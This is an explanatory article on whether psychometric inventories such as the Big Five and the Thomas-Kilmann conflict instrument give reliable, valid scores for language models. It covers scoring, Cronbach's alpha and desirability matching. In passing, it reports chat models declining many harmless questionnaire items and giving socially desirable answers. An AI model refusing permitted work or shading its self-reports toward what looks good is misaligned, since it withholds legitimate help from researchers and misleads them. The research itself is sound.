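# Psychometric self-report inventories given to language models: reliability and validity

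## What a self-report inventory assumes, and how a model is made to answer one

A self-report inventory is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves by responding to short statements or questions, called items. Psychologists use the responses to compute scores for one or more traits, which can include personality, values and habits such as how a person handles conflict. Since 2022 researchers have also been giving inventories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In one of the first of these studies, *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a 60-item personality questionnaire and a 21-item values questionnaire, and scored the answers as they would have scored a person's.

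People want these scores for different reasons. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worry in their survey of the field, *Humanizing LLMs*, that a model's apparent traits may influence its users, especially adolescents. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, want a few cheap questions to predict how a model will behave as a tutor or a financial adviser, so that developers can spend less on long behavioural trials. Other researchers tell a model to play a particular person and use its answers in place of a human survey respondent's. All of these uses require the score to carry information about something beyond the questionnaire.

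### Items and scoring

Most personality research on language models uses the Big Five, which describes personality by five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives some typical items, such as "Make friends easily" for extraversion. The respondent rates how well the statement fits on a five-point rating scale, or Likert scale, from "very inaccurate" (1) to "very accurate" (5).

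"Prefer to be alone" also measures extraversion, but it is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the trait score. "Very accurate" scores 1 and "very inaccurate" scores 5. Someone who answers "very accurate" to the first statement and "moderately inaccurate" to the second gets 5 and 4, which average to an extraversion score of 4.5. Longer tests, such as the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 300-item IPIP-NEO, a free alternative to a commercial test, also average the item scores for each trait after reversal.

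Inventories include reverse-keyed items partly to detect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Researchers will still miss it if they look only at averages. GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model that Song and colleagues tested, chose "very accurate" for 98.89% of the items, yet its openness score was 3.38, against 3.44 for people. Its agreement with positively keyed items and with reverse-keyed items had largely cancelled out, so the score looked ordinary but contained no information about openness.

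The main alternative to the rating scale is forced choice, where the respondent has to choose between statements, compare them or rank them. For example, two of Song and colleagues' items, "I make friends easily" and "I work hard", could be paired. Choosing the first would give a point to extraversion and none to conscientiousness. Both statements are flattering, but the respondent can choose only one, so the format may reduce socially desirable responding, which means giving the answer that looks good instead of the one that fits. However, simple scoring can produce ipsative scores, which always add up to the same total across scales and so show only relative preference.

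### Reliability and validity

Averaging the answers makes sense only if the respondent understands the statements and has something to report about them. One trait also has to influence the answers to all the items in its scale, and that trait has to last longer than the sitting. Psychologists test such assumptions under the headings of reliability and validity.

Reliability is the consistency of a score, and researchers can check it in several ways. Internal consistency is the extent to which respondents who agree with one item on a scale, such as extraversion, also agree with the others. Test-retest reliability compares scores from the same test given twice. Alternate-forms reliability compares scores from two versions that are worded differently but intended to mean the same thing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which covers tests of sexism, racism and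 morality, applies this last idea to models by rewording items, reversing the order of answer options and even changing the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence. It also includes human answers as a baseline, which is sensible because people don't answer a reworded question in exactly the same way either.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation of a score. A scale has convergent validity if it correlates with another test of the same trait, and it should correlate less with tests of other traits. Factorial validity concerns which items vary together. If a test is meant to measure five traits, factor analysis (a statistical method for finding groups of items that rise and fall together) should recover roughly those five groups. A scale has criterion validity if its scores are related to some outcome outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work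 for Large Language Models?* gives the example that a model with a high score on a sexism inventory should also use sexist language when it writes reference letters.

A test can be reliable without being valid. A respondent that picks the first option every time is as repeatable as one could wish.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach published in 1951. For a scale of $k$ items,

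$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. The variance of the total equals the item variances added together, plus twice the covariance of every pair of items. When items rise and fall together the total therefore varies much more than the separate items would suggest, the fraction gets small, and alpha approaches 1.

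If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the total score has a variance of 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10, because there are six pairs. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) treats 0.7 as acceptable, 0.8 as good and 0.9 as excellent. If the covariances were zero, the total variance would be 4 and alpha would be 0. If they were negative, alpha would be negative too.

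Alpha also rises with the number of items, as Serapio-García and colleagues warn, so a high alpha is weaker evidence of consistency on a long test than on a short one. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait. If each item has a variance of 1 and each pair has a covariance of only 0.1, alpha is 0.87, even though any two items are only weakly correlated.

The more serious difficulty with models is that the variances in the formula are all calculated across respondents. If all respondents give identical answers, every variance is zero, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and alpha is undefined. Serapio-García and colleagues had to drop two items for one of their models because its answers to them never varied.

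Suppose a researcher runs one model a hundred times and its answers vary slightly, each item independently of the rest. The item variances are small but positive and the covariances are about zero, so alpha is about zero. It would be wrong to conclude from that alpha that the model's answers are inconsistent, because the model produced almost the same profile every time.

### Who the respondents are

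When people take an inventory, each person is a respondent, but with a language model the researcher has to decide what counts as one. Published studies use different models, repeated runs of the same model, or personas (characters described in the prompt that the model is told to answer as).

If each model is a respondent, a high alpha means that models which agree more than others with one extraversion item also agree more with the remaining ones. This design tests whether models differ from one another along a trait, but its sample size is a weakness. Researchers often run each model several times, which makes the data set look bigger than it is, and a factor analysis may then mix run-to-run noise with differences between models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) repeats its factor analysis on 25 average profiles, one per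 model, to remove the variation between runs, and reports nearly the same factors.

Repeated runs of a single model measure how much its output varies. Miotto and colleagues requested 100 answers to each item at each of ten settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how randomly a model chooses words. (At an eleventh setting, zero, GPT-3 always gave the same answer.) On honesty-humility, one of the six traits in their questionnaire, the standard deviation of GPT-3's scores was 0.05 at the lowest of the ten settings and 0.24 at the highest, against 0.50 to 0.71 in the human comparison groups. They suggest that GPT-3's lower figures may be evidence of a consistent personality. But the human figures measure the spread between different people, so they aren't really comparable with the spread between one model's attempts. The right human counterpart would be the same person taking the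 test a hundred times.

Repeated runs of one model also do not count as separate respondents. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), which studies the cultural values that a system called JEV expresses, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.997 over 30 calls. This measure of test-retest reliability compares stable differences between respondents with the noise between repetitions, and a value of 1 means that each respondent gives identical answers every time. JEV's answers varied so little that 30 calls contain barely more information than one, so the study bases its statistics on 12 matched persona profiles instead of on the calls.

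Researchers usually create variation in a model's answers by giving it personas. Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions from a dialogue data set (one describes a person who gardens, takes photographs, travels and bakes pies) and combined them with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. In this design, a high alpha means that a description that raises one extraversion answer also raises the others. It is evidence that the model can keep a character consistent across a questionnaire, but little evidence of how the model answers without an assigned character.

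Personas also reproduce a human population poorly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 31 models each gave 20 answers for each of 30 personas, built from real survey respondents. For 29 of the 31 models, the personas' average answers varied less than the people's answers, with a mean standard deviation of 0.55 against 0.83. More damagingly, the correlation between a persona's average answer and the answer of the person behind it was 0.05 on average and 0.26 for the best model, so the variation among personas mostly did not reflect the differences between those people.

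*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) has a useful way of keeping these sources of variation apart. It treats each answer as the sum of an overall mean for the question, a stable deviation that belongs to the persona, and a remainder that changes from call to call:

$$Y_{ior} = \mu_o + u_{io} + \epsilon_{ior}$$

Here $i$ is the persona, $o$ the question and $r$ the repetition. An alpha over personas depends mainly on $u$, while an alpha over repetitions of one persona depends only on $\epsilon$. The same model could therefore have an alpha of 0.9 over personas and 0 over repetitions without contradiction.

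Some designs mix the categories. In their main analysis, Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) without using personas, which gave 54 conditions per model. They then repeated the study with personas. Correlations from the first design describe how a model's answers shift with its settings, a narrower question than how one model differs from another.

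### Giving the test to a model

A language model's raw output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the researcher has to turn these probabilities into a rating. Miotto and colleagues used the most direct method. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing the instructions, the scale and one statement, followed by the cue "Response:", and the model nearly always completed it with a number.

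The other method takes the answer from the model's probabilities instead of its generated text. For Google's PaLM models, Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, "1" to "5", and recorded the highest. When they had no access to the probabilities, they used software that restricts the model's output to the permitted options. Song and colleagues also recorded the most probable answer, arguing that sampled answers change with every administration and can't be replicated. They did this once with the letters that label the options and once with the text of the options, because some models tend to pick a particular letter regardless of what it stands for.

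Recording only the model's most probable answer makes the result repeatable but discards the rest of the distribution. A model that assigns 51% probability to "agree" and 49% to "disagree" gets the same score as one that assigns 99% to "agree".

Researchers must also decide whether the model sees each item alone or together with the rest of the form. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately so that earlier items could not influence later answers. Miotto and colleagues did the same at first, but then repeated the values questionnaire with all previous items and answers included in the prompt, since a person filling in a form remembers their earlier answers. With isolated items, GPT-3 rated nearly everything as important. When the prompt included its earlier answers, the average for security fell from 5.87 to 2.69 on a six-point scale and power fell from 5.34 to 2.92, while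 stimulation stayed above 5.

Miotto and colleagues interpret this as GPT-3 becoming more coherent and more like a human respondent. The model may instead have been continuing a pattern in the text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The procedure changed the profile far more than the temperature did.

Including the earlier answers in the prompt also changed the correlations, which affects alpha. If the researcher sends each item in a fresh conversation, the answers later grouped as one "run" are independent of one another. Over repeated runs under fixed settings, such items can covary only by chance, whatever the model is like. The GPT-3 data fit this: with isolated items, the correlations between values stayed below 0.25 at each temperature. The correlation between achievement and power over all temperatures, for instance, was 0.17 with isolated items and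 0.92 with the earlier answers in the prompt. Internal consistency over repeated runs therefore depends partly on how the researcher delivered the questions.

Finally, models sometimes don't answer. Miotto and colleagues excluded 1.73% of the personality answers, mostly because GPT-3 had replied to the statement in words. Current chat models decline far more often. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven inventories to nine models, five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a fresh request. If a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they asked again, and they recorded the answer as missing after five failed attempts. Even so, 13.32% of the items went unanswered. The rate was 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model left more items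 unanswered in English than in Chinese.

Missing answers were more common for some traits than others. On the 50-item Big Five inventory in the set, about a quarter of the extraversion answers were missing, as were 27% of those for emotional stability (neuroticism scored in the opposite direction). For social dominance and sadistic impulses, where the respectable answer is obvious, the rate was below 3.4%. Shao and colleagues could identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers from the pattern of missing items alone, with 67% to 78% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They argue that researchers should analyse refusals as data, which seems right. Each trait score in their study is the average of the items the model answered, so two models' extraversion scores may be based on different questions.

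Retries hide refusals, because a model that declines four times and picks "agree" on the fifth attempt gets the same record as one that agrees at once. Restricting the output to the permitted options hides even more, since the model then has no way to decline. A refusal rate of zero may just be a result of that restriction.

### Scores as response tendencies

Researchers can give a language model an inventory without deciding whether it has a personality. Shao and colleagues treat their scores as response tendencies, meaning that a given model, under a given prompt and in a given language, tends to rate some items high and others low. They make no claim about an inner state that produces the ratings, and they attribute the shared pattern in their results (high scores on prosocial scales, low ones on dominance) to training and safety measures rather than character.

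This claim is weaker than the one psychologists make about people, and much easier to test. Repeated runs show whether the tendency is stable, and rewording shows whether it depends on the exact phrasing. Predicting the model's behaviour in another task also requires criterion evidence, and Shao and colleagues list broader behavioural validation among the things still missing. Even the weaker claim can fail. If a harmless rewording reverses the order of two models on extraversion, then neither score described a general tendency that needs explaining.

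## The Thomas-Kilmann conflict instrument and its matched pairs

The Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument is a forced-choice inventory of how people handle disagreements. The management researchers Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann published it in 1974, and companies still use it to train managers and teams. It has 30 pairs of statements, and the respondent picks the statement in each pair that better describes their behaviour. The scoring is simple enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see how pairing affects scores for both people and language models.

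The test describes conflict behaviour on two axes. Assertiveness is how hard people try to satisfy their own concerns, and cooperativeness is how hard they try to satisfy the other person's. Competing is assertive and uncooperative, accommodating is cooperative and unassertive, collaborating is high on both axes, avoiding is low on both, and compromising is in the middle. If one flatmate wants to practise the trumpet while the other wants to study, competing, for the trumpeter, means playing anyway, accommodating means putting the trumpet away, and avoiding means saying nothing and going out. Compromising might mean practising for half an hour, while collaborating would mean finding a solution that fully satisfies both, such as a practice room nearby.

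People admire cooperativeness more than assertiveness. Kilmann and Thomas (1977), in *Developing a Forced-Choice Measure of Conflict-Handling Behavior*, describe an experiment in which 150 people negotiated and then rated their opponents. How favourably people described an opponent correlated 0.61 with the opponent's cooperativeness and -0.15 with their assertiveness. Anyone who wants to make a good impression on a conflict questionnaire therefore knows roughly what to answer.

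### The desirability problem

Robert Blake and Jane Mouton introduced the five modes in 1964, along with a test that had one statement for each mode. In *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*, Kilmann recalls that over 90% of managers ranked themselves highest on collaborating and lowest on avoiding, but that their subordinates had a very different experience of them.

Thomas and Kilmann measured how closely people's self-ratings followed the desirability of the statements in Blake and Mouton's test and two later ones. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's questionnaire asks people to rate 25 proverbs. Jay Hall's has 12 groups of five statements, which people rate from 1 to 10 with no ties within a group. One group of students rated how desirable each statement was, and another used the statements to describe themselves. The correlation between a statement's desirability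 and its average self-rating was 0.94 for Blake and Mouton, 0.88 for Lawrence and Lorsch and 0.87 for Hall. When the ratings were averaged for each of the five modes, the correlations were 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, so desirability accounted for 88% to 96% of the variance between the modes' average self-ratings.

These figures concern group averages and don't prove that anyone was pretending. People who really did collaborate often, and thought well of it, would produce the same correlation. But the tests would still be flawed, because they could not distinguish these people from a group that only wanted to look collaborative.

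### Edwards and the matching of statements

The psychologist Allen Edwards had worked on this problem in the 1950s. For his personality inventory, the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, he had people rate how desirable each statement was, then paired statements that described different traits but had similar ratings. He reasoned that if both statements look equally good, the wish to look good gives the respondent no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to depend on something else.

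Critics soon found that the matching hadn't worked very well. Kilmann and Thomas report that Norman Corah and colleagues tested items from Edwards's inventory in 1958 and found that people could readily pick the more desirable statement in most pairs. The proportion of people who chose a statement as the more desirable one correlated 0.88 with the proportion of another group who chose it to describe themselves. That correlation is about as high as those for conflict questionnaires with unmatched statements.

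Marvin Feldman and Corah suggested two explanations in 1960. The initial ratings might have been too imprecise, or a statement's desirability might change when people see it next to another. They recommended matching statements on their individual ratings, then testing the finished pairs and revising those that failed.

Kilmann and Thomas followed a variation of this advice. They wrote ten statements for each of the five modes and had 33 management students at the University of California, Los Angeles rate all 50 on Edwards's nine-point scale of desirability. They then paired statements from different modes whose average ratings differed by only a few hundredths of a point. They made three pairs for each of the ten combinations of modes, 30 in total.

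Kilmann and Thomas looked for pairs on which people's choices split about evenly. They didn't have anyone rate the desirability of the finished pairs, although Feldman and Corah had advised it. In a group of 35 professionals, 7 of the 30 pairs deviated significantly from a 50-50 split. Kilmann and Thomas wrote new versions of these, often by adding a word such as "occasionally", tried them on 40 more students, and kept the ones that passed.

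An even split is an odd target. If one statement in a pair looks much better than the other, most people will probably choose it, so the check catches bad matches, but it also catches pairs on which most people really do behave one way. If every pair split exactly 50-50, each mode would average 6, whatever the group's true habits. Scores on the final test are less even than that. *Technical Brief for the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* (Schaubhut, 2007) published norms from 8,000 American workers, whose typical score was about 4 or 5 for competing and 7 or 8 for compromising.

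Matching can also change what a scale measures. Kilmann and Thomas found it hardest to write collaborating statements that didn't sound too good and avoiding statements that didn't sound too bad. Respondents therefore choose between a rather muted version of collaborating and a rather respectable version of avoiding.

### How much desirability remained

To test the result, Kilmann and Thomas had 29 students rate the desirability of the statements and 86 others take the test. For each pair, they subtracted the rating of statement B from that of statement A and correlated the difference with the proportion of people who chose A. The correlation was 0.21, so desirability accounted for 4% of the variance in that proportion across pairs. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.16 to 0.53. A moderate effect is therefore possible, but even the upper end of the interval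 is well below the correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 for the older tests. But part of the improvement was guaranteed, because pairs that split evenly leave little variation for desirability to explain.

The correlation across the five mode averages was 0.41, which accounts for 17% of the variance. Kilmann and Thomas correctly call this non-significant, but that means little because a correlation across only five data points must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

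Their results for individuals are less favourable to the test. The 86 students also completed the Edwards and Crowne-Marlowe scales, which measure the tendency to describe oneself favourably. People who scored high on either scale tended to score higher on collaborating, in the new test as in the three old ones. High scorers on the Edwards scale also scored lower on avoiding. The authors concede that they cannot claim their test guards against individual distortion any better than the others did. One possible explanation is that people who care most about appearances can still tell which statement is about collaborating. The authors also mention that confident people may really collaborate more and avoid less, in which case the correlation isn't a bias.

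The matching also depends on language. *Technical Brief for the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* (Johnson, Thompson and Anderson, 2014), a study for the test's publisher, reports the same analysis for 12 translations. The pair-level correlation was significant in Dutch (0.44), European French (0.46) and Simplified Chinese (0.59), but not in the other nine. In the Chinese version, desirability accounted for 35% of the variance. A researcher who gives a model the test in English and Chinese would therefore be using two tests that control for desirability to different degrees.

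### Scoring and the fixed total

A mode's score is the number of times the respondent chooses its statements. Each mode is paired with each of the other four three times, so it appears in 12 pairs and can score from 0 to 12. Every pair adds one point to one mode, so the five scores always total 30. The scores are therefore ipsative, meaning they show only relative preference.

The fixed total has a consequence for correlations. Because the total is the same for everybody, its variance is zero, so the variances and covariances of the five scores must cancel out. Writing $X_j$ for the score on mode $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ for its variance across respondents,

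$$\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)=0$$

There are 5 variances and 20 covariances (10 pairs of modes, each counted in both directions). If all the variances equal $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation is $\bar r$, then

$$5\sigma^2+20\,\bar r\,\sigma^2=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r=-\tfrac{1}{4}$$

With $n$ scales the result is $-1/(n-1)$. The derivation uses only the fact that each respondent's scores add up to 30, so it holds even if everyone tosses a coin for each pair. Every score then has a variance of 12 × 1/4 = 3. Any two modes share three pairs, each of which gives a point to one mode or the other, so their covariance is -3/4 and their correlation is exactly -0.25.

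In Schaubhut's sample, the variances of the five modes range from about 4.8 for compromising to 7.8 for competing. These differences hardly affect the average correlation between modes, which would be -0.25 if the variances were equal. Weighting each correlation by the product of the two modes' standard deviations gives an average of -0.253.

Kilmann and Thomas consider the negative correlations an advantage. They want to measure each mode's share of a person's conflict behaviour, and a larger share for one mode leaves less for the others. The average correlation between modes was 0.12 on the Lawrence-Lorsch questionnaire and 0.06 on the Hall questionnaire, which they attribute partly to people who rate everything high or everything low. That's a reasonable defence of the format, but it means a negative correlation between two modes on this test shouldn't count as a discovery. If a study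 of fifty models reported that those which collaborate more also compete less, much of that result would come from the scoring.

Ipsative scores also don't show how often a respondent uses each mode. Suppose Anna has 150 conflicts a year and handles 50 by collaborating, 40 by compromising, 30 by accommodating, 20 by avoiding and 10 by competing. Ben has only 15 conflicts, and his numbers, in the same order, are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If both always choose the statement that describes what they do more often, both score 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0, even though Anna competes ten times a year and Ben once. Someone whose numbers were 32, 31, 30, 29 and 28 would also get these scores, despite having almost no preference between the modes.

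Kilmann, in *Which Conflict Mode Is Used Most Frequently?*, makes the same point about people who face different amounts of conflict, and warns against comparing raw scores between people. He recommends converting raw scores to percentiles, which compare the respondent with a norm group. This helps because a raw score of 6 is fairly high for competing but fairly low for compromising. Percentiles can't restore the lost information, however, because Anna and Ben will still get identical results. Recovering something closer to absolute levels requires a different scoring method, based on item response theory.

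### Reliability and later criticism

The reliability figures come from Thomas and Kilmann's *Comparison of Four Instruments Measuring Conflict Behavior* (1978). They calculated Cronbach's alpha for 86 management students, and 76 took the test again after four weeks. Johnson and colleagues also retested people on the 12 translations, after two weeks, with 59 to 113 people per language.

| Mode | Alpha (86 people) | Test-retest, four weeks (76 people) | Test-retest, two weeks: lowest and highest of 12 translations |
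|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.81 |
| Collaborating | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| Compromising | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Avoiding | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.25 to 0.58 |
| Accommodating | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.63 |

The average alpha is 0.60, and only the competing scale exceeds the 0.7 that Serapio-García and colleagues treat as acceptable. The older questionnaires averaged lower, at 0.45 for Lawrence and Lorsch and 0.55 for Hall. The retest figure of 0.15 for collaborating in Simplified Chinese means that the first score barely predicted the score two weeks later. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the retest figures for the translations are below ideal, and leave open whether the samples, the method or the translations caused this.

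They did not calculate alpha because, they argue, it undervalues these scales: the total is fixed, so only four of the five scores can vary freely, and each answer counts towards two scales. This is partly right, but the effect seems too small to explain the low figures. If respondents each had a strict ranking of the five modes and always followed it, with all rankings equally common, a mode would score 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 18. Its 12 items would have variances of 1/4 each, or 3 in total. Alpha would then be 12/11 × (1 − 3/18), or 0.91, which is below 1 even though the respondents are perfectly consistent, but far above 0.43.

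Independent researchers have criticised the test on similar grounds. *Measuring Conflict Management Styles* compares it with a rival test, the ROCI-II, using 133 business students who rated themselves and their teammates during a management simulation. The ROCI-II had higher internal consistency.

There is also little evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. When Thomas and Kilmann correlated it with the three older questionnaires, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.59 for competing, but only 0.21 to 0.23 for collaborating and 0.02 to 0.24 for compromising. They attribute the low correlations to differences in content, since Hall's compromising items, for instance, are mostly about pressing one's case until it starts to offend. Low agreement with the older tests isn't necessarily a bad sign, because social desirability had distorted them, but the validity of the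 new scores still has to be shown some other way. In 1977 Thomas and Kilmann said they did not yet have strong evidence from behaviour.

### Two models that would get misleading profiles

Suppose a language model always picks the collaborating statement when there is one and otherwise chooses at random. It scores 12 for collaborating. Each of the other four modes appears in 9 of the remaining 18 pairs, and their scores would average 4.5 even if the model didn't choose at random.

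A second model always picks option A. Kilmann and Thomas split each mode's statements evenly between A and B. If the final version kept that balance, this model scores 6 on every mode. The table shows where the two models would stand among American workers, based on Schaubhut's norms.

| Mode | Always collaborating, otherwise random: score | Percentile | Always option A: score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
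| Competing | 4 or 5 | 44 or 57 | 6 | 69 |
| Collaborating | 12 | 100 | 6 | 41 |
| Compromising | 4 or 5 | 7 or 15 | 6 | 27 |
| Avoiding | 4 or 5 | 22 or 34 | 6 | 49 |
| Accommodating | 4 or 5 | 30 or 46 | 6 | 62 |

The first model would be scored as unusually reluctant to compromise and about average at competing, but neither description would have any basis. People tend to choose compromising often and competing rarely, so a random score of 4 or 5 is low for compromising and average for competing.

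The second model's result is worse because it looks normal. The publisher classes the top quarter of scores as high, the bottom quarter as low and the rest as medium, and a 6 is medium for all five modes. A model that ignored the statements would therefore be described as a balanced person with no habits to correct. A model that answered at random would also average 6 on every mode.

### A sound way to administer it

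Repeating the test with the two statements in each pair swapped would reveal a model that always picks A, provided that the researcher compares the answers pair by pair. Such a model scores 6 on every mode in both orders, so its profile stays the same, but it chooses a different statement in all 30 pairs. A model that answers at random would choose the same statement in both orders for about 15 of the 30 pairs, and one that responds only to the content would do so for all 30.

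Language models often favour an option because of its position, so presenting each pair in both orders should be standard. If the model chooses the same statement both times, that statement's mode gets one point. If the choice changes with the order, each mode gets half a point, and the researcher counts the pair as undecided. The scores still total 30, and the more pairs are undecided, the less the profile can be trusted.

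The researcher should give the model each pair in a fresh conversation and run the whole set perhaps 20 times, which makes 30 × 2 × 20 = 1,200 short requests per model. The spread across runs measures how much the model's answers vary under fixed settings. Calculating a useful alpha would instead require many models, each represented by its average answers.

The instructions also need care, because they ask people to think of situations in which their wishes differ from someone else's, and it isn't obvious what this means for a chatbot. Its answers could refer to a user who rejects its advice, a negotiation it conducts for a client, or no particular situation. The situation matters even for people. In a study that Kilmann and Thomas summarise, students who answered with their teachers in mind scored higher on avoiding than any group that had taken the test with the normal instructions. Shao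 and colleagues used a standard opening prompt for their seven rating-scale inventories, which included a rule for how an AI should apply the questions to itself. A conflict test needs such a rule too, and the published results should state it.

The desirability ratings behind the pairs came from 33 students in Los Angeles around 1973. A language model may consider different things admirable, especially after training that rewards helpfulness. A researcher could check this by asking the model, in separate conversations, how desirable each statement is, and then correlating the difference within each pair with the model's choices. The same calculation gave a correlation of 0.21 for people. If it gave 0.8 for a model, the pairs would not be matched for that model, and its collaborating score would be open to the same objection as the scores of Blake and Mouton's managers.

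### What is known about models' conflict styles

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study of how reliable language models' scores on the 30 pairs are. Copyright may be part of the reason, since researchers can't freely reprint the items alongside their results. Some of the content is on the open web, though, so models could have been trained on it. The available evidence on how models deal with conflict comes from studies that use the five modes as labels or not at all.

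For *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,834 dilemmas based on Indonesian news reports and gave them to 50 models. (Pancasila is Indonesia's state ideology, whose five principles include national unity and social justice.) Each dilemma has four possible answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer with one of the five conflict modes. The researchers also ran a test without the options, in which they told the models to respond as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila and had GPT-4o-mini label the responses. For most models, the large majority of answers were collaborating, often more than 75%. The share was highest in models such as GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. People also chose collaborating most often, but their answers were spread more evenly over the five modes. Two smaller models adapted to the region, SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabatai, were closer to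 the human pattern, with more avoiding and competing.

The comparison with people is weak because the models wrote freely, while the human answers appear to be the multiple-choice ones. 185 Indonesians gave those answers, five per question. They had to pick one of four courses of action, and in 92.3% of the questions each of the four had a different label. A model writing freely could mention everybody's concerns and propose a meeting, which GPT-4o-mini would presumably label as collaborating. When the models had to pick from the same four options, their answers were much closer to people's. With no instruction to play a citizen, GPT-5.4 chose the most popular human answer, or one tied for it, in 73% of the dilemmas. The format may therefore account for a good part of the gap between models and people.

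Supryadi and colleagues interpret the collaborating answers as a trend towards socially desirable behaviour. They may well be right, but open answers can't establish this because the model doesn't have to give up one attractive option for another. The matched pairs were designed to require that choice, and they could show whether GPT-5.4 would still choose collaborating three times out of four when the alternative sounded just as good.

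Two studies from the University of Southern California had models take part in a dispute. Both use a collection of role-played conversations in which a buyer and a seller argue about a sports jersey for the buyer's sick nephew and must settle matters such as a refund, a negative review and an apology. The researchers compared 248 conversations between people with conversations between two copies of a model. Each copy's prompt included a Big Five profile, drawn to match the distribution of profiles among the human participants.

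Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran 250 disputes with each of four models in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*. According to an automatic classifier, all four models expressed more anger than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the most, at more than twice the human average, but it almost never walked away from the negotiation, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash did so at a rate of 0.53. Despite its anger, Claude's mix of tactics, such as stating facts, making threats and offering concessions, was the closest to the human one.

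The follow-up, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), looked at how each side responded to the other's last move. The three models in this study answered cooperative moves with cooperation more consistently than people did. When the other side turned competitive, GPT-4o mini escalated readily, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always calmed things down, and people did some of both, depending on the situation. People also spent much of the early conversation establishing the facts, while the models other than Claude mostly skipped this and made proposals instead.

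The assigned personalities did not affect results as they do in people, either. Models with a more agreeable profile got significantly worse deals in all three cases, but no trait predicted the result among the human participants. Every model was playing a character, and playing it badly, which limits what can be learned from the disputes about a model's own style. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

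Still, the disputes make it hard to accept that language models are simply collaborative. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke off about half of its negotiations, and GPT-4o mini quickly returned hostility. The five-mode labels in the Indonesian study come from dilemmas in which the model had nothing at stake, while the jersey dispute gave it a position to defend. Nobody has yet tested the same models on both the 30 pairs and a dispute, so it is unknown whether a model that chose collaborating on the test would also collaborate with a hostile buyer.

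## Two Big Five inventories given to eighteen models

Researchers have tested Big Five inventories on language models far more thoroughly than the Thomas-Kilmann instrument. Serapio-García and colleagues, mainly from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, make the strongest case that these inventories can work. They conclude that personality scores are reliable and valid for larger models trained to follow instructions. Their preprint appeared in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version in December 2025.

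The eighteen models come from five families: Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT. Six are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other twelve are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions. The newest is GPT-4o from August 2024, so by late 2026 all eighteen are several generations old.

### How the questionnaires fit together

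Each model answered the IPIP-NEO, the much shorter Big Five Inventory (BFI) and eleven other short scales. The eleven scales measure positive and negative emotion, four aspects of aggression, three values (achievement, conformity and security) and two kinds of confidence in one's own creativity, all of which correlate with personality in people. Each of the 419 items across all the tests appeared with the same 1,250 combinations of biography and wording, so each model gave 523,750 answers.

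Reusing the combinations lets the researchers pair scores from different tests. One biography says "I'm usually very shy," so a model that plays this character consistently should score low on extraversion in both inventories. Most of the 50 biographies mention only jobs, relatives, pets and favourite foods, so the model has to infer a personality from very little.

### Reliability and agreement between the inventories

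To test reliability, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega, and required at least 0.7 on each. Lambda-6 measures how well the other items predict each item, and omega measures how much the items reflect one common factor. For validity, they required the two inventories' scores on the same trait to correlate at least 0.6. This correlation also had to exceed the correlations between different traits by 0.4 on average.

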